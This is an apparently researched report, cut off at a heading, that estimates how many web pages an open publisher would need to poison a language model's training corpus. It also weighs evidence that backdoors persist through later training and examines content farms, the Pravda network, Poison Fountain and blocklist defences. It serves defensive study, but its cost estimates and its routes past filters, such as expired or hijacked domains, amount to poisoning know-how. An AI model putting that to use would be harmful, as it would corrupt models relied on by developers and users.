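Graf and colleagues tested programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place while a page loads, and concluded that they do not get text into training corpora. Such advertisements put a paying customer's words on well-known pages, but CCBot does not run the script that fetches them, so the stored copy contains an empty slot.

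Paying to publish a page does not guarantee that it will enter a training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how many posts their comment attack would need, but not what it would cost in dollars. At their estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to post on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages to allow for lower rates. The attacker could not choose which pages were included.

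The published estimates measure such different things that none can stand in for another:

| Estimate | What it covers | Price | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M | under $60 a year | Whether anyone downloads the dataset afterwards |
| Alber and colleagues | Writing 2,000 false medical articles | $5 | Publishing, crawling and filtering |
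| Alber and colleagues | Writing 40,000 articles, for a corpus the size of Llama 2's | under $100 | The same |
| Graf and colleagues | 250 documents planted through comments | 100,000 to 1 million pages | Any sum of money |

These prices don't include the risk of getting caught. ICANN's contract requires registrars to act against domains used for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting visitors to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these. A site full of misleading articles isn't on that list, so a registrar would often have no duty to remove it, though its own terms of service may be stricter. Hosting companies and free platforms also set their own rules.

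ICANN's rules also require domain owners to give their registrar accurate contact details, and the registrar can suspend a name if the owner deliberately supplies false ones. A privacy service hides the details from the public but not necessarily from a court. Payment records and registration dates provide further evidence about the owner. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks partly by checking when domains had last changed owners.

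The legality of poisoning a model from one's own website would depend on the country, the intent and the damage. Publishing false statements is often lawful, but defaming a company, impersonating one or planting a backdoor to break into computers is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Registering 400 domains in one name also makes them easy to connect, and disguising the connection adds work.

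## Estimating whether an open publisher could reach that number

To get 250 documents into a training run, an open publisher would have to publish anywhere from about 1,900 to more than two million pages. This estimate uses published rates where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

| | High exposure | Middle | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 43% (one small site, July 2026) | 20% (assumption) | 5% (assumption) |
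| Retention rate, English pages | 31% (FineWeb) | 14% (Dolma 3) | 0.7% (DCLM-Baseline) |
| Share sampled for training | 100% (assumption) | 45% (GPT-3) | 32% (assumption) |
| Pages per surviving document | 7.5 | 79 | 8,900 |
| Pages for 250 documents | 1,900 | 20,000 | 2.2 million |

The 43% comes from suganthan.com, whose owner works in search marketing, so it is probably high for a new site. The 5% is a guess, though GPTBot reached only 3.6% of the pages in Cloudflare's sample over two months. The 32% assumes that a developer takes 1.2 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens.

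Of the three rates, retention matters most, because it differs 44-fold between the outer columns, while capture differs about ninefold and sampling threefold. The low-end retention rate of 0.7% is also poorly measured, since it rests on about four surviving pages. Using the 7% implied by Mohri and colleagues' token counts for the same pipeline lowers the low-exposure figure to about 220,000 pages. The target number of documents matters as much as the rates, because a behaviour that needs 2,500 documents needs ten times as many pages in every column.

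The formula treats the capture rate as fixed, but Common Crawl takes a limited number of pages from each domain, so the rate falls as a site grows. Counting domains avoids this problem. In the middle column, about 4,000 captured pages would yield 250 documents. At 62 pages per domain, the average in recent crawls, the publisher would need 64 domains, which cost about $830 a year. The high-exposure column would take 13 domains and the low-exposure one about 1,800. These figures assume a corpus built from a single crawl. If the corpus merged many crawls, the publisher would need fewer domains, since CCBot can pick up different pages each time. But the typical domain probably supplies fewer than 62 pages, which would raise the number needed.

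### Why the average misleads

At the middle rates, a publisher who puts up 20,000 pages would get an expected 252 documents into the corpus. If each page were kept or dropped independently, the count would have a standard deviation of about 16. It would nearly always fall between 205 and 300, with a slightly better than even chance of reaching 250.

Pages from one publisher don't survive filtering independently of one another, because blocklists, quality classifiers and deduplication tend to treat similar pages alike. FineWeb's filters, for example, kept 69.1% of the pages from one blogger's home-made tarpit and none from the Iocaine tarpit.

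Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the pages' fates are independent and 1 if all the pages share one fate. For *n* pages that each have a probability *p* of surviving,

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 20,000 pages, even a correlation of 0.05 (an invented value) multiplies the variance by about 1,000 and raises the standard deviation from 16 to about 500, twice the average of 252. Because a count can't fall below zero, a spread that wide means that most attempts end far below the average and a few far above it.

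This clustering can help a publisher who expects fewer than 250 documents and hurt one who expects more. A publisher who expects 25 has practically no chance of reaching 250 if the pages are independent. If all the pages share one fate, an expectation of 25 could mean a 10% chance of getting 250 in and a 90% chance of getting none. For a publisher who expects 2,500, success is nearly certain if the pages are independent, but clustering makes it uncertain. A risk assessor who only compares the expected count with 250 could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

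Several builders also filter the same crawl. If each of five pipelines had an independent 10% chance of admitting a source, the chance that at least one would admit it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Builders borrow each other's rules, so the real figure would be lower. The publisher also can't choose which corpus includes the source or who trains on it, which matters much more to someone targeting a particular company's model than to a vandal.

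### The argument, premise by premise

The case for taking open publishers seriously rests on four premises:

1. The number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as training sets grow.
2. A small site can hold that many pages.
3. Enough of the pages survive crawling, filtering and sampling.
4. The planted behaviour survives the training that follows.

All four have to be true of the same kind of poison.

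The evidence for a constant count covers only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. Larger models do seem easier to poison. At a fixed dose of poison, the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with each increase in model size and showed no sign of levelling off at 4 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the number needed rises with scale, but the number could still be large, since 2,500 documents had almost no effect in the same study.

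A small site can hold a few hundred or a few thousand pages, but its capacity hardly matters when CCBot takes only a few dozen of them. The laboratories' own crawlers may request far more. GPTBot made 151 million requests to Silvers's experimental site in five months, although what OpenAI kept from that site is unknown. It would be more useful to estimate how many domains a publisher could use than how many pages one site could hold.

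Whether the poison would survive filtering is harder to judge, because filters would probably reject much of the random text used in the 250-document experiment. The figure of 250 was not established for fluent poison, which is usually said to pass filters about as often as ordinary text. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pipeline and that the major laboratories' crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's.

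An attacker would probably find it easier to get enough pages to survive into a training corpus in languages with little text online, where the same number of pages makes up a larger share of the available text. Someone assessing a model for such a language shouldn't rely on estimates from English.

The evidence conflicts most on the fourth premise. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made fine-tuned models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then deactivated the backdoor, so the trigger no longer made a visible difference.

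That backdoor came from fine-tuning data, which an open publisher can't normally reach. Backdoors from pretraining data have sometimes survived later training better. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning and preference training. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the everyday trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts before preference training and reinforcement learning, and on 92.7% afterward.

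In both experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the training data. The gibberish backdoor also survived later training at 0.001%, but the command-running one nearly stopped working at lower doses. At the full dose, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents. At the middle rates, an open publisher would have to put up about 40 million pages to get that many into the training data. The documents were short, so putting the same text into pages of 1,680 tokens would reduce the total to 4.7 million pages, if longer pages worked equally well. Even that is more than an ordinary publisher would be likely to put up.

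The table sets the evidence side by side for three behaviours.

| | Gibberish after a trigger | Favouring a brand | Running a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that were enough | 250 | About 6,000 short texts, for a shift of 9 to 11 points | About 500,000 |
| Does the number stay constant? | Yes, up to 13 billion parameters | Roughly, up to 1.3 billion | Unclear |
| Would the text pass the filters? | Doubtful, because most of it is random | Probably | Probably, but untested |
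| Does the effect survive later training? | Yes at 0.001% of the data, untested at 250 documents | Mostly not | Yes at the largest dose |

No attack in the table has good evidence for every premise. The gibberish backdoor needs the fewest documents, but its text is the least natural. The brand preference would be the easiest to get past the filters, but instruction tuning removes most of it. Combining the best result for each premise from different attacks can make the argument look stronger than it is.

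A single study could test all four premises together by sending a fluent poison through a real pipeline, training on what survived, and then applying ordinary post-training. The 250-document study by Souly and colleagues was not such a test.

### How official bodies and laboratories rate the threat

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) assesses poisoning differently for predictive and generative models. It calls poisoning attacks on predictive systems, such as spam filters, "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. It says attacks on generative models "may be practical" because poisoning a relatively small portion of the data can be enough, and that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

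NIST published this in March 2025, seven months before the 250-document result. Its real-world cases include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. All of these systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could send material straight to them. The cases show that people will try to poison a system when they can reach it, but they are weak evidence about pretraining on web pages.

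Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, was less guarded in conference slides the same year. He wrote that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures, and added "Large-scale poisoning is feasible!" For a corpus the size of FineWeb, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or about 89,000 pages of the length used in the 250-document study. Getting that many pages into a corpus would take an open publisher a lot of work.

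The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the 250-document study, says that "almost anyone can create this content" and that attacks could be more feasible than people had believed. The first statement is about writing and publishing the content, which is the easiest part of an attack. The announcement does not estimate how much of that content would reach a training run.

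OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks data and model poisoning among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* put it fourth. In the 2026 list, published on 4 August, it is fifth in the order that SC Media gives. "Excessive agency", giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third and pushed the categories now fourth and fifth down a place, so the drop probably doesn't mean that practitioners worry less about poisoning.

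The ranking is also of limited use for judging web pages. OWASP's category covers tampering with pretraining data, fine-tuning data and the data an application searches. Its pretraining examples are buying listed addresses and timing edits before a snapshot, neither of which is ordinary publishing. A high rank also doesn't imply many attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* makes that point about prompt injection, which has topped the list three times in a row.

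When Anthropic announced the 250-document result in October 2025, it argued that the finding was of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty had always been getting material into the training data at all. It added that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer instead. The 1,200-fold spread in the estimates above supports this argument. For simple backdoors, the number of documents needed is probably not the largest uncertainty.

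Anthropic also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. Clustered survival strengthens this argument a little, because a defender who finds one bad page can check everything else from the same source, though someone still has to find that first page.

A year later, Hu and colleagues, most of them Anthropic staff or members of its fellows programme, were less optimistic. They argue that developers can't assume later training will clean up a poisoned corpus, and that because the attack needs so few documents, a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Standard tests didn't reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions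 before they happen, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. That would stop a harmful command whatever its cause, but it wouldn't help with a model that had learned to favour one car maker.

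## What content farms and search spam have already done to web corpora

People mass-produced web pages for profit long before anyone trained a language model on them. Their output gives an idea of how much text ordinary publishers can get into an archive such as Common Crawl. It is weaker evidence of how that text affects a model, because most of these publishers wanted search rankings or advertising income and had no interest in training data.

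### From link farms to Panda

Search engines treat a link as a kind of recommendation, so spammers built link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to raise their rank. Webb, Caverlee and Pu (2006) assembled an early public collection of nearly 350,000 spam pages by following links in spam emails. Many spam sites copied text from elsewhere. Heidemann and a colleague later built software to detect such copying and tested it on several collections, including Common Crawl's 2009/10 archive.

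Content farms paid people to write new text instead. The best known was Demand Media, founded in 2006, which owned the how-to site eHow. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reports that the company used software to estimate how much advertising income an article on a popular search phrase would earn over several years. More than 7,000 freelancers then produced 5,000 articles and videos a day for $10 to $20 each. Fortune's *analysts like demand media its writers not so much* (2011) quotes an analyst who counted 2 million articles in a year, and gives the company's revenue for the previous year as $253 million. At 5,000 pieces a day and $20 each, this work cost at most about $37 million a year.

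Content farms depended on Google sending searchers to pages that matched their search terms, even if the pages had little to offer. In January 2011, Google said that "pure webspam" had decreased and that attention had shifted to content farms, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Forecloses On Content Farms With "Panda" Algorithm Update*. Google first launched a narrow change against sites that copy other people's text, which noticeably altered less than half a per cent of results.

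Panda, launched in the US that February, was much broader. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and lowered the rankings of sites that copied content or added little value. It also addressed 84% of the several dozen domains that people had blocked most using a Google browser extension. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) said the company was extending Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries.

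Demand Media largely escaped the February launch, but an update in April hit eHow hard, according to Nieman Lab's *Demand Media*. The company's audience fell from 75.5 million visitors in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July, and its share price dropped from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October. It responded by deleting thousands of redundant articles, requiring writers to know their subjects and halving its spending on cheap how-to articles. It also moved into video and material people might share on social networks.

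The recovery didn't last. Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that eHow's US audience fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. A year later Demand Media wrote off $232 million of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets bought. socalTECH's *Demand Media Loses CFO As Revenues Decline* (2014) says the company blamed lower traffic and advertising yields. Panda was probably one of several causes.

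Panda worked because a content farm needs human visitors to earn money. Someone trying to poison a corpus needs only a visit from a crawler. CCBot doesn't use Google's rankings, so it can fetch a page as easily after Google demotes it as before.

Google also judged whole sites, and its guidance for site owners warned that weak pages on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest (Google, 2011). The corpus filters described earlier mostly score one page at a time, so a site's poor pages don't count against its better ones.

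Articles have also become far cheaper to produce. Demand Media paid $50,000 to $100,000 in fees for a day's output. At the price Alber and colleagues paid for their false medical articles, 5,000 articles would cost $12.50.

### The spam cluster of October 2017

Common Crawl was already trying to limit spam in 2016, when Nagel told a user in *how complete is CommonCrawl?* that its crawler, CCBot, didn't follow links directly because the archive would then contain too many duplicates and too much spam.

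In October 2017, CCBot crawled a large cluster of link spam. Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, used the graph of links between sites to identify 300,000 spam domains. CCBot had captured 56 million pages from 70,000 of them that month, out of about 3.6 billion pages from 26 million domains in the whole crawl.

The spam domains averaged 800 captured pages each, compared with about 138 per domain for the crawl as a whole. At the time, they were also nearly as likely as other domains to be included in Common Crawl. CCBot reached about 23% of the known spam domains, while the 26 million domains it reached overall were equal to 28% of those in the graph.

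It did much better against subdomains. The spam domains had 2.25 billion hosts, 44% of all hosts in the graph, but supplied only 1.5% of the pages. Most of the subdomains gained the spammers nothing in the crawl.

Common Crawl's *November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced its first active measures against link spam, which penalised the domains it had identified. Until then, its policy had been to steer CCBot towards relevant pages without excluding spam, which it considered a valid subject of research. It gave mainly technical reasons for the change. The link-spam cluster had made the crawl harder to run, and Common Crawl wanted to prevent such clusters from dominating later crawls.

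The same announcement argued that spam shouldn't matter for language processing as long as it made up a very low percentage of documents. That is true of harm that depends on the share of bad text. But if a simple backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of corpus size, 250 documents could be enough, and they would make up about 0.000007% of a crawl that size.

Corpus builders still use these old crawls. FineWeb draws on 96 of them, going back to 2013, and almost certainly includes the October 2017 crawl. If its filters kept only one in a thousand of the cluster's pages (an invented rate), 56,000 documents would remain, more than 200 times the number in the gibberish experiment. Nobody is known to have traced a model's behaviour to the cluster, as one would expect if its pages existed only to carry links.

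### Generated text in finished corpora

Some of the machine-made text in early corpora came from a reputable source, Google Patents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the 2021 audit of C4, found that the site supplied more tokens than any other domain. Google Patents translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in another language. For some older patents, software had first read the text from scanned pages, which can add errors before translation.

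This text was in C4 because Google Patents is large, well linked and written in complete sentences, which C4's rules favor. Nobody had tried to get it into a corpus. The audit examined machine-generated text only in this domain, so it doesn't show how much of C4 was machine-translated. Its researchers described counting machine-generated documents as an open research problem.

Newer audits use language models to search for problems. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) gave an AI agent the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, and told it to find where the data fell short of its makers' claims. The agent could report a problem only if it recurred across documents, sites or crawls, a database query could retrieve the affected documents, and the agent had measured how many there were.

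These rules suit an audit for spam or bad translation, which tend to affect many documents in the same way. They are less suited to detecting deliberate poison, because under the instructions a single strange document doesn't count as a finding. A few hundred poisoned pages on different sites, each worded differently, might never qualify.

To find text generated by the tools that website owners use against crawlers, Zhang and colleagues started from known sources and looked for their pages in Common Crawl. They found 564 documents from addresses disclosed on Reddit and another 4,353 on two sites that nobody on Reddit had mentioned, both run by the developer of the Iocaine tarpit. A search based only on public tips would therefore have missed about 88% of the generated documents they found.

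### How much of the crawl AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives the most careful estimate of AI text in Common Crawl. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 (range 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a language model wrote or edited. The estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which made up 58% of captures over the whole period studied. If that proportion held in August, about 300 million pages in that month's crawl were at least that long and contained AI text.

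The researchers arrived at the figure in three stages:

1. They sampled about 20,000 domains from each of 71 crawls, deliberately taking more of the best-connected domains than chance would have given them, and then pages from each domain. This came to 5.1 million pages.
2. They ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page and a second one, Binoculars, on the English pages. Binoculars was too poor at recognising AI text in other languages to be worth using there.
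3. They corrected the results for the detectors' mistakes and weighted them to match the make-up of the whole crawl.

The correction matters because detectors both miss AI text and flag human text. In its simplest form it is

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In an invented example, a detector flags 22% of all pages, wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones and catches 85% of AI-written ones. The estimated share of AI-written pages is then (0.22 − 0.02) ÷ (0.85 − 0.02), or 24%. The actual model also lets the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site.

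Crawls from before ChatGPT should contain almost no AI text, so they served as a check. Even after the correction, the estimated share of AI text in 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the domains were. Some of the 24% could therefore still be error, but well under half.

The share differs greatly between parts of the web:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI text |
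|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 24% |
| On the best-connected 0.001% of domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-connected 90% of domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English detected | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A new publisher's site would normally start among the least-connected domains, where more than a quarter of pages already contain AI text, so generated pages wouldn't stand out. A corpus builder who discarded everything a detector flagged would lose a large part of the small-business and personal web, along with some human-written text.

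How much of this text a corpus contains depends heavily on the corpus's age. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which implies that it was about 11% in January 2025. The 2019 crawl behind C4 predates nearly all of this text, but about a quarter of the pages in the latest crawls are affected.

Other estimates measure different things. A study by the marketing company Graphite, cited in the paper, covered only newly published English articles and found that the AI share rose sharply and then levelled off from early 2025. This is consistent with the continued rise in Common Crawl, because the AI share of all existing pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. Pew Research Center sampled English pages from Common Crawl but reported the share that a single detector flagged, without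 correcting for the detector's mistakes. Another study found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

None of these figures is an estimate of AI content farms. The 24% includes both a dog-walking company that asks a chatbot to tidy up its homepage and a site that generates a thousand articles a day to sell advertising. To count farms, researchers would have to classify whole sites by their output and purpose. The closest study in the review covers websites dominated by generated text, but only publishing and commercial ones.

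The 24% figure also doesn't measure how much text is machine-translated. It includes text that a language model wrote or revised, so it excludes the output of older translation software, such as the kind used for patents, but might include a page translated by a modern chatbot.

### The Pravda network

Graf and colleagues distinguish attempts to influence what a model tells its users from attempts to make the model itself worse. The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of the first.

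The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European language model, summarises what investigators have reported since. The network had more than 190 websites in multiple languages and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the paper, its main purpose was apparently to flood the training data of language models, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. A 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers.

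The network's output is the best-supported part of this account. Its sites average roughly 19,000 articles a year each, or about 50 a day, and the network as a whole publishes nearly twice as much as Demand Media did. The claim about its purpose is an inference. Publishing far more than people will read does suggest that the intended audience isn't human, but content farms published on a similar scale to attract search traffic years before chatbots existed. The network's operators might also want search traffic, or they might be paid by the article.

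The chatbot audit is even harder to interpret, because most leading chatbots can search the web and repeat pages they were never trained on. If no established news outlet has covered a rumour, a search may find mainly Pravda pages. This lack of better sources on a subject is sometimes called a data void. The audit's figure of one third could therefore come from search results or from training data.

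Several tests could separate the two:

- Ask the same questions with web search turned off. If the false answers mostly disappear, retrieval was probably responsible.
- Use a model whose training ended before the rumour first appeared. Any repetition of it must then come from retrieval.
- Compare rumours that reputable outlets have debunked with similar ones that they ignored. A data void should produce false answers mainly for the second group.
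- Search the Common Crawl index and open corpora for the network's domains, which would show whether its articles were there to be trained on at all.

The audit's headline figure covers only answers about the network's own narratives. Most people ask about other things, so the figure doesn't measure an ordinary user's chance of encountering this propaganda.

Publishing many pages does not guarantee a large presence in the archive. If every site had its own domain and CCBot captured the average of 62 pages from each in every monthly crawl, it would store about 141,000 pages a year, or 4% of the network's output. Sites that share a registered domain would also share its URL budget. The actual number per site may be higher or lower than the average, but the estimate shows that the crawl can miss most of what a mass publisher produces.

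The TildeOpen developers nevertheless removed the network's domains from their training data, as part of a wider filter against Russian state propaganda that covers all domains sanctioned under EU law. They believed they were the first to do this for a language model. The precaution takes little effort and is particularly useful for smaller languages, in which a few thousand articles could be a noticeable part of the available text. But if the false answers come from retrieval, cleaning the training data won't stop them.

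### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain openly pursue the second aim. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that the project had launched in early January, although Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. The organizers ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to an endless supply of faulty text and code. They write on the project's website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this.

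The code Poison Fountain supplies is about as faulty as the text described earlier. Of the 164 code samples that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, 57.9% misused a real programming interface and 56.7% had broken logic. The StarCoder2 pipeline hardly changed the share with at least one defect, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% afterwards. Real code has faults too, and by one automatic check Poison Fountain's code had fewer than an established code corpus, with 3.0% of files importing something that could not be found, against 10.0%.

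Poison Fountain's weakness is that little of its material has reached Common Crawl. Six crawls from January to June 2026 captured 14 of its pages, ten of code and four of text, out of more than 12 billion, or about one page in 900 million. The project depends on other people's sites to pass the material on, but all 14 pages came from the developer's own address. Zhang and colleagues identified one independent deployment, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

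The 14 pages are a minimum, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request and nobody can find copies by searching for known passages. The laboratories' own crawlers may also have collected far more of it than CCBot did. But other evidence also suggests that the operation is small. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum.

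No one has published a test of what this material does to a model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train one. The experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that general damage depends on the share of corrupted text. If so, a few dozen pages, or even a few thousand, would make no measurable difference to a corpus of billions. The project would have to grow enormously to achieve its stated aim through the public web. It might work better with code, since there is much less code than web text, and a separate tool already uploads the faulty code to public repositories.

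Deliberate poisoning also seems rare among people who dislike AI. In the AI debate communities on Reddit that Zhang and colleagues studied, only 4.6% of the actions against AI involved data poisoning. Most of the actions aimed at training data were attempts by artists to protect their images. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 llms.txt files that CCBot collected in July. Two thirds came from a plugin, and a few contained instructions meant to hijack a model that read them. Those instructions would take effect when a chatbot reads the file, so they wouldn't need to enter a training corpus.

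### Many pages, or a few with one purpose

Mass publishers have already published as many pages as a targeted attempt would need. At the middle rates in the previous section, getting 250 documents into a training run takes about 20,000 published pages, which Demand Media put out in four days. Even the low-exposure estimate of 2.2 million pages is only a little more than the company's human writers produced in a year.

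An attacker could also get enough domains into a crawl, though the earlier estimate of 64 was probably too low. That estimate assumed an average of 62 captures per domain, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a median of 9 to 28 eligible pages per domain in the two least-connected groups of domains. At that rate, 4,000 captured pages would take about 140 to 440 domains. The 2017 spam cluster got 70,000 domains into a single crawl.

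However, neither the cluster's pages nor eHow's articles on wedding showers and tomatoes contained a particular behaviour for a model to learn. A backdoor needs a few hundred documents that all link the same trigger to the same response. Spam is therefore good evidence that open publishers can fill a corpus with their pages, but on its own it is poor evidence that they can change a model in a chosen way.

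Propaganda comes closer, because it repeats the same claims. Suppose one in every thousand Pravda articles in 2024, or 3,600 in all, promoted the same invented story. If CCBot captured 4% of them and FineWeb's filters kept 31% of those, the rate at which they keep English pages, about 45 would reach the corpus. That is far fewer than the 6,000 or so short texts Graf and colleagues used to plant a brand preference. The network would get more copies of each story into the corpus by concentrating on fewer stories, but this would make them easier to recognise.

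Past spam also drew attention because of its size. Google acted against content farms because their articles crowded its results, Common Crawl penalised the spam cluster because it strained the crawler, and VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 coordinated sites. A publisher with 200 dull websites would cause none of these problems, and an audit that looks for recurring faults could easily miss its pages. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

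## Domain reputation, blocklists and provenance checks

Fluent poisoned text may pass filters that score how well a page reads, so a corpus builder can also screen pages by their source. A domain blocklist removes every page from the listed domains. A reputation score rates a domain by its links, age or past behavior. A provenance check looks at who controlled a page and whether it has changed since it was indexed.

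How well each of these defenses works depends on whether the poison is on a newly registered site, an expired domain that a new owner has bought, or a reputable site that an intruder has hijacked.

### Blocklists

Several corpora, including RefinedWeb and FineWeb, use a blocklist that corpus builders call UT1, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at the Université Toulouse Capitole in France. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), the paper behind the OSCAR corpus, schools usually use the list to control internet access. Both people and robots add entries, and Prigent updates it two or three times a week.

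*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes in detail how the team applied a domain blocklist. They banned about 4.6 million domains, 98.9% of them adult sites. Most of the rest were phishing or malware sites, and a few thousand were for dating, gambling, file hosting or hate speech. Penedo and colleagues reused part of this setup in FineWeb to remove adult content. The pipeline in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) also begins by dropping adult domains.

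These pipelines therefore use the blocklist mainly as a pornography filter. The Toulouse list also has a fake news category, which had 1,085 entries in October 2024 according to a daily copy kept by the GitHub user olbat (2017), *UT1 Blacklists*. The RefinedWeb team did not select that category.

Checking a domain against a blocklist takes almost no compute, but correcting the list takes human work. When the RefinedWeb team ran its blocklist over 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. Fewer than 100 harmless domains, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, accounted for a significant part of the loss because each had thousands of pages. The team found them by inspecting every domain with more than 4,000 matches, so it would have missed a wrongly blocked site with 200 pages.

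Some builders add their own rules to the list. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also blocked any host where the share of pages containing a dating site's name or a forbidden expression exceeded a small threshold. The researchers preferred blocking too much to blocking too little, and they acknowledge that their list contains many harmless sites.

A domain gets onto a list only after a person or a robot finds the site and assigns it a category. A site registered last month that publishes gardening articles fits no category. An expired domain keeps its status when someone new buys it, so an unlisted domain stays unlisted after a hostile buyer takes it over, and a former casino's domain may stay blocked after a bakery buys it. The list does have a category for "reaffected" websites, presumably ones that have changed hands or purpose, but that category had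 eight entries in 2024. A hijacked site may be added to a malware list if it attacks visitors, but a few added paragraphs of text are no reason to list it because they don't harm visitors.

Lists also go out of date. In 2019 the owners of YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, moved it to a new address, newspunch.com. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) gives this example and reports that over half the domains on unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019 were dead.

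A search engine doesn't need blocklist entries for sites that have gone offline, but a corpus builder does, because old crawls still contain those sites' pages. Builders should therefore keep dated copies of a blocklist. If a domain was blocklisted in 2018 and a new owner registered it in 2024, a builder should exclude its pages from the 2018 crawls but perhaps not from the 2026 ones.

### Rank in the link graph

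A builder could also discard domains that few other domains link to. Common Crawl publishes a harmonic centrality rank for every domain in its web graph, so this check requires one download and a lookup per page.

Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, tested how well links separate spam from good sites. They ranked the domains in two academic crawls, one of 6.3 billion pages and one of a billion, and opened the top 1,000 from each ranking in a browser to check for spam. PageRank's top 1,000 included more than 30 spam domains, one of them in the top ten. Ranking sites by the number of domains that link directly to them cut the spam to a third or a quarter of that. Ranking by the number of domains exactly two links away did best, with one spam domain in the larger crawl and two in the smaller. Computing that number exactly takes about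 5 trillion random memory accesses for the larger crawl, but the researchers' method of estimating it was within 1% on average and 36,000 times faster.

Those results cover only the top of the ranking. Cui and colleagues wanted to identify domains that a crawler can safely visit at full speed. All other domains get a slow default rate, so the researchers saw no need to distinguish spam from obscure but legitimate sites lower down. A corpus builder worried about open publishers needs to make that distinction and can't do so from link counts.

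In the same study, the researchers compared their lists with Google's old public score for pages, which ran from 0 to 10. Among the domains that Google scored 0, 57% were not spam, and among those with no score, 68% were not. A builder whose cut-off discarded both groups would have lost more legitimate sites than spam. Every domain in these groups had made the top 1,000 of at least one ranking, and the researchers did not check new sites with few links, which might fare better or worse.

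A strict cut-off on rank would exclude most new poisoned sites, along with nearly every other new site. It would still admit a re-registered expired domain for as long as the old links to it last, and a hijacked newspaper site, which would rank very high.

### Common Crawl's link-spam rule

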